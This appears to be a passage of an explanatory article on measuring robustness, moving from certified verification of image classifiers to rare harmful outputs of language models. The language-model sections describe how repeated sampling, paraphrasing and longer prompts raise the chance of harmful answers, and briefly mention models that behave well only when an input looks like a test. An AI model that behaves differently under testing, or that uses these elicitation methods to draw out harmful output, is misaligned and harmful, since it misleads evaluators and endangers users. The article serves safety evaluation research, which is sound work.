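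With 15 minutes of processor time per task, the eight programs on average answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. Their results have improved since Manino and colleagues released the first version of the tasks in 2023, but the programs are far from ready to check a network that reads road signs.

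Theory suggests this task is harder than ordinary verification. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that checking a network with rounded numbers is PSPACE-complete when the requirement can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes both co-NP and PP.

The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the requirement only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted range of inputs. If the network's output meets the conditions for a failure only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result no longer counts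 against a tool that reported a proof.

Attacks and sampling largely avoid the problem, since engineers can run them on the deployed network. Any failure they observe there is real, whatever its cause. The 3/n bound also accounts for rounding, provided that the test uses the same hardware, precision and batch size as the finished product.

### What each number costs and guarantees

The table compares the methods for a single input.

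| Method | Result | Main cost | What can make the result wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Upper bound on the radius | Many runs of the network | Testing a different system from the deployed one |
| Verifier | Lower bound on the radius | Time, which can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs | Rounding and programming errors |
| Sampling without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability | About 3/p runs to show that it is at most p | An unlucky sample, or noise unlike that in use |
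| Multilevel splitting | Estimate of a rare failure probability | Often far fewer runs than sampling | Failures that the score does not lead to |
| Counting by branch and bound | Upper and lower bounds on the probability | Time, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs | Rounding, programming errors, or noise unlike that in use |

The time needed for sampling depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be. To show that failures occur less than once in a billion changes, sampling needs three billion runs, or 38 days for one picture at Cohen and colleagues' speed. A proof that covers the whole range of the noise rules out failures altogether, and the time it takes depends mainly on the network and the range. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 tasks within a limit of 100 seconds each. For networks of this size and small input changes, a proof can therefore be faster than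 sampling and give a stronger guarantee. For large networks under strong noise, a verifier will usually run out of time or find a counterexample, but sampling can still measure how often the label changes.

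## Whether rare failures are acceptable when someone looks for them

Researchers who measure the probability of robust behaviour mostly worry about accidents, and those who demand worst-case guarantees about attackers. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be excellent for a network that faces only fog and sensor noise, but an attacker can keep trying inputs to find one that makes it fail.

This disagreement is especially sharp for language models. A language model continues a text, called a prompt, by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful answer on another.

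### How repetition changes a small risk

If each try fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Tries | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

Whether a rare failure is acceptable depends partly on who sends the queries. If a million people each send one query to a model that fails once in a million queries, there will be about one failure on average, and each person's risk is one in a million. If one person sends all the queries, that person has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure. This hardly matters if the failure is a rude answer, but if it is instructions for making a weapon, one may be all the person needs, provided they can tell working instructions from wrong ones.

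The formula also assumes independent tries. An image classifier gives the same picture the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by showing it again. But a language model that samples its answers can respond differently to the same prompt, so sending it again counts as a new try.

### What counts as a small change to a prompt

In Hornischer's example of a model that robustly mentions Paris, only the answer is random, so a high probability of mentioning Paris doesn't show how the model responds if the user words the request differently. The probability also depends on how the program picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, it gives the same answer every time, so the probability is either 0 or 1.

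Hornischer suggests treating synonymous prompts as similar, to cover changes to the prompt itself. If synonymy is strict, prompts form separate groups, each with one meaning. The theorem about fixed ranges then only requires the model to behave the same way within each group, which most users would want anyway. But rewordings usually shift the meaning slightly, and a long chain of them could turn a harmless question into a dangerous one. If such chains connect all prompts, only trivial behaviour can be globally robust, as with the chain from 8 down to 6.

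Counting changed letters would give a proper distance between prompts, but it would poorly reflect changes in meaning. Adding the word "not" changes three letters and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Because there is no agreed distance for text, a robustness radius given without its distance measure means even less for a prompt than for an image.

Even ordinary rewordings can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, it was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful paraphrase. Someone repeating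 the query would need almost 8 million tries to reach a 63% chance of a harmful answer with the original wording, and three with that paraphrase.

The lowest of these estimates are uncertain, because the team could compare its method with only 10,000 sampled answers per query. The high estimates are more reliable, because the team confirmed by ordinary sampling that those paraphrases produce harmful answers after fewer tries.

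### Failures by number of attempts

Many safety tests record one answer per query. Angell and colleagues compared a single answer, generated by always choosing the most probable token, with 10,000 answers per query. They used 313 harmful queries and five small models that developers had trained to refuse such requests.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on the single try | Queries with at least one in 10,000 answers |
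|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one attempt per query, but not after 10,000. Such differences arise because models with the same average failure rate can fail in different ways. If one model fails 1% of the time on every query and another always fails on the same 1% of queries, then after 100 attempts per query the first has failed at least once on 63% of queries and the second on only 1%. A developer who reports attack success rates should therefore state the number of attempts, and preferably give results for several different numbers of attempts.

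A program judged which answers were harmful, and its errors also add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would find a "harmful" answer to 63% of queries even for a perfectly safe model. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%, which suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, since an error rate above about one in 50,000 would by itself have produced a higher figure. This limit on the error rate applies only to Olmo's answers, and the judge may make more mistakes on another model's.

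Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also use importance sampling. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is its probability in the original model, and q(x) is its probability in the altered one. Suppose each harmful answer is 5,000 times as probable in the altered model, and 250 of 500 sampled answers are harmful. Each harmful answer counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250/(500 × 5,000), or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would find no harmful answer 95% of the time.

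In tests, importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It can also underestimate the probability of harmful answers if the altered model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer the original would give.

### Forecasting failures that testing has not found

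A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, while users later send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the risk at the larger scale from the smaller test. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model shows an unwanted behaviour, even if none of its answers do. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

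The forecast assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten, where p is the highest probability expected among n queries. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. The first two rows represent measurements, and the last two represent the forecast.

| Queries | −ln p | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.00012 |
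| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.0012 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.0063 |

The factor here is 0.75. Jones and colleagues estimate it by taking logarithms and fitting a line to the ten riskiest test queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts this linear pattern for many distributions.

The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ones. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

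Most of these tests counted only one particular harmful sentence as "the behaviour", because computing a model's probability of producing a given sentence takes little compute. This leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test that used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its answers. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling later provided a way to count all harmful answers with less compute.

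The highest probability alone can understate the danger. If someone sends n different queries once each, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If someone sends 1,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query causes one reliably. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data.

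Their method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model's answers, which the forecasts do not cover. Angell and colleagues make a similar assumption. They used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the rest probably closely resembled paraphrases they had already measured.

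Jones and colleagues also point out that searching directly for failures can turn up some so rare that no user would ever meet them, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. A forecast avoids the first problem, but a determined attacker may still find failures whose forecast probability is negligible.

### Probabilities as low as one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study random prompts instead of random answers. They ask how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token, when the model always outputs its most probable token. For each of eight kinds of prompt, they ran three small models on about 4.3 billion random prompts and selected tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They then tested whether other methods could estimate these probabilities with only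 65,536 runs.

One group of methods, which includes importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the token and corrects the estimate for the search. The other extrapolates from the network's internal values without finding any such prompt. Wu and Hilton's best extrapolation method splits the internal values from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations. This works only if the two parts are independent, as when estimating how often two dice both show a six from separate records of each die.

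The search methods gave better estimates overall. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because a search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because all codes are about equally likely.

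Wu and Hilton hope to use estimates of very low failure probabilities to guard against a model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. They would choose a distribution broad enough to give every prompt the model could meet at least some small probability w. If a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt fails with a total probability below w, it cannot fail on any of those prompts, which is a worst-case guarantee. But for random prompts of 20 tokens from the 48,262-token vocabulary of the models they studied, w is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴, far below the one-in-a-billion probability they tested.

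Which method is best also depends on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Lower scores are better. If the true probability is one in 10 million, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero scores infinity, so each method's estimates were first adjusted using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

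*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The paper also adapts multilevel splitting to a language model's internal values. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. An engineer preparing for attacks might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

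All of these tests concern a single output token in small models, while a harmful answer or action usually takes many tokens. An estimate also doesn't show what a failure would look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No earlier training method beat the simple approach of collecting real examples by repeated sampling and training the model on them. That approach takes a lot of computation for the rarest behaviours, because sampling has to continue until they appear.

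### When a prompt can make rare behaviour likely

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that seems to make low failure rates worthless against attackers. They conclude that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can make it likely. The theorem treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved part:

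P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone supplies a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The weight α is greater than zero.
2. Whatever the prompt, the next sentence from the bad part has an average score of at most γ, a negative number.
3. The two parts stay distinguishable. On text from the bad part, each further sentence favours that part over the good one by at least β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

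For any ε above zero, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof uses the rule for updating odds on new evidence. A prompt that is more probable under the bad part shifts the model's weight towards that part. With β = 1, each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad part by about 2.7, so 14 sentences multiply them by more than a million, enough to raise a part with a weight of one in a million to about even odds.

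The required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, a weight α of one in a million requires 18 sentences, and a weight of one in a billion requires 25. Making the bad part 1,000 times rarer reduces accidents by about the same factor, but an attacker needs only seven more sentences. If we measure distance by the number of sentences in the prompt, the theorem gives an upper limit on a robustness radius, and a tiny failure rate raises that limit very little.

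Wolf and colleagues also consider common defences. If the developer places fixed instructions before the user's prompt, the length in the theorem grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the length grows by (ln n)/β, or about seven sentences for 1,000 answers when β = 1.

In an experiment with the chat model Llama 2 13B, about three sentences were enough to reverse its behaviour on the trait agreeableness, which roughly agrees with the theory. But nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so the experiment used a separately trained model in its place.

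The theorem assumes much more than a positive probability of bad behaviour. A model that ignores its prompt and gives a harmful answer one time in a million has a positive probability of behaving badly, but no prompt can make this more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no part that keeps behaving badly. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how far real models divide into such parts.

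The second assumption is also demanding, since the bad part must keep behaving badly even after a prompt asks it to stop. The conclusion covers only the next sentence, not a whole answer or a series of actions. It also applies only to the model itself, and a developer can limit prompt length, as Wolf and colleagues note, or check answers with a separate program before the user sees them. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a low failure rate as protection against attackers, but it does not prove that every language model is open to attack.

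### Accidents, attackers and systems that face both

For accidents, the right measure is the probability of robust behaviour, together with the number of uses and the harm from each failure. The required failure rate can still be extremely low. If a model will answer a billion queries and the chance of any catastrophic failure must stay below 1%, the failure rate per query must be below about one in 100 billion. Showing this by plain sampling would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

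The probability is also useful against an attacker who can only repeat the same request, if the developer states how many tries the attacker gets. With a failure rate of one in a million and a limit of 1,000 tries, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker can open 1,000 accounts, that chance rises to 63%.

Developers need a worst-case measure when an attacker can choose the input. For images, this is a certified lower bound on the robustness radius, using a distance that covers the changes the attacker can make. Prompts have no agreed distance, so developers can instead record how many attempts and how much effort skilled testers needed to cause a failure. This record is weaker than a proof because a better attacker may need less of both.

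A car's camera meets both fog and deliberately altered signs, and a public chatbot has both ordinary users and attackers, so these systems need both measures. Improving one measure can worsen the other. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large in Llama 2's chat model, which developers had trained on human ratings of its answers, as in the version before that training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt. If β rises fivefold, α, the weight of the bad part, has to fall from one in 100 to one in 10 billion to keep ln(1/α)/β, the main term in the prompt length, the same. If α fell only to one in a million, accidents would be 10,000 times rarer, but this term would be 40% smaller.
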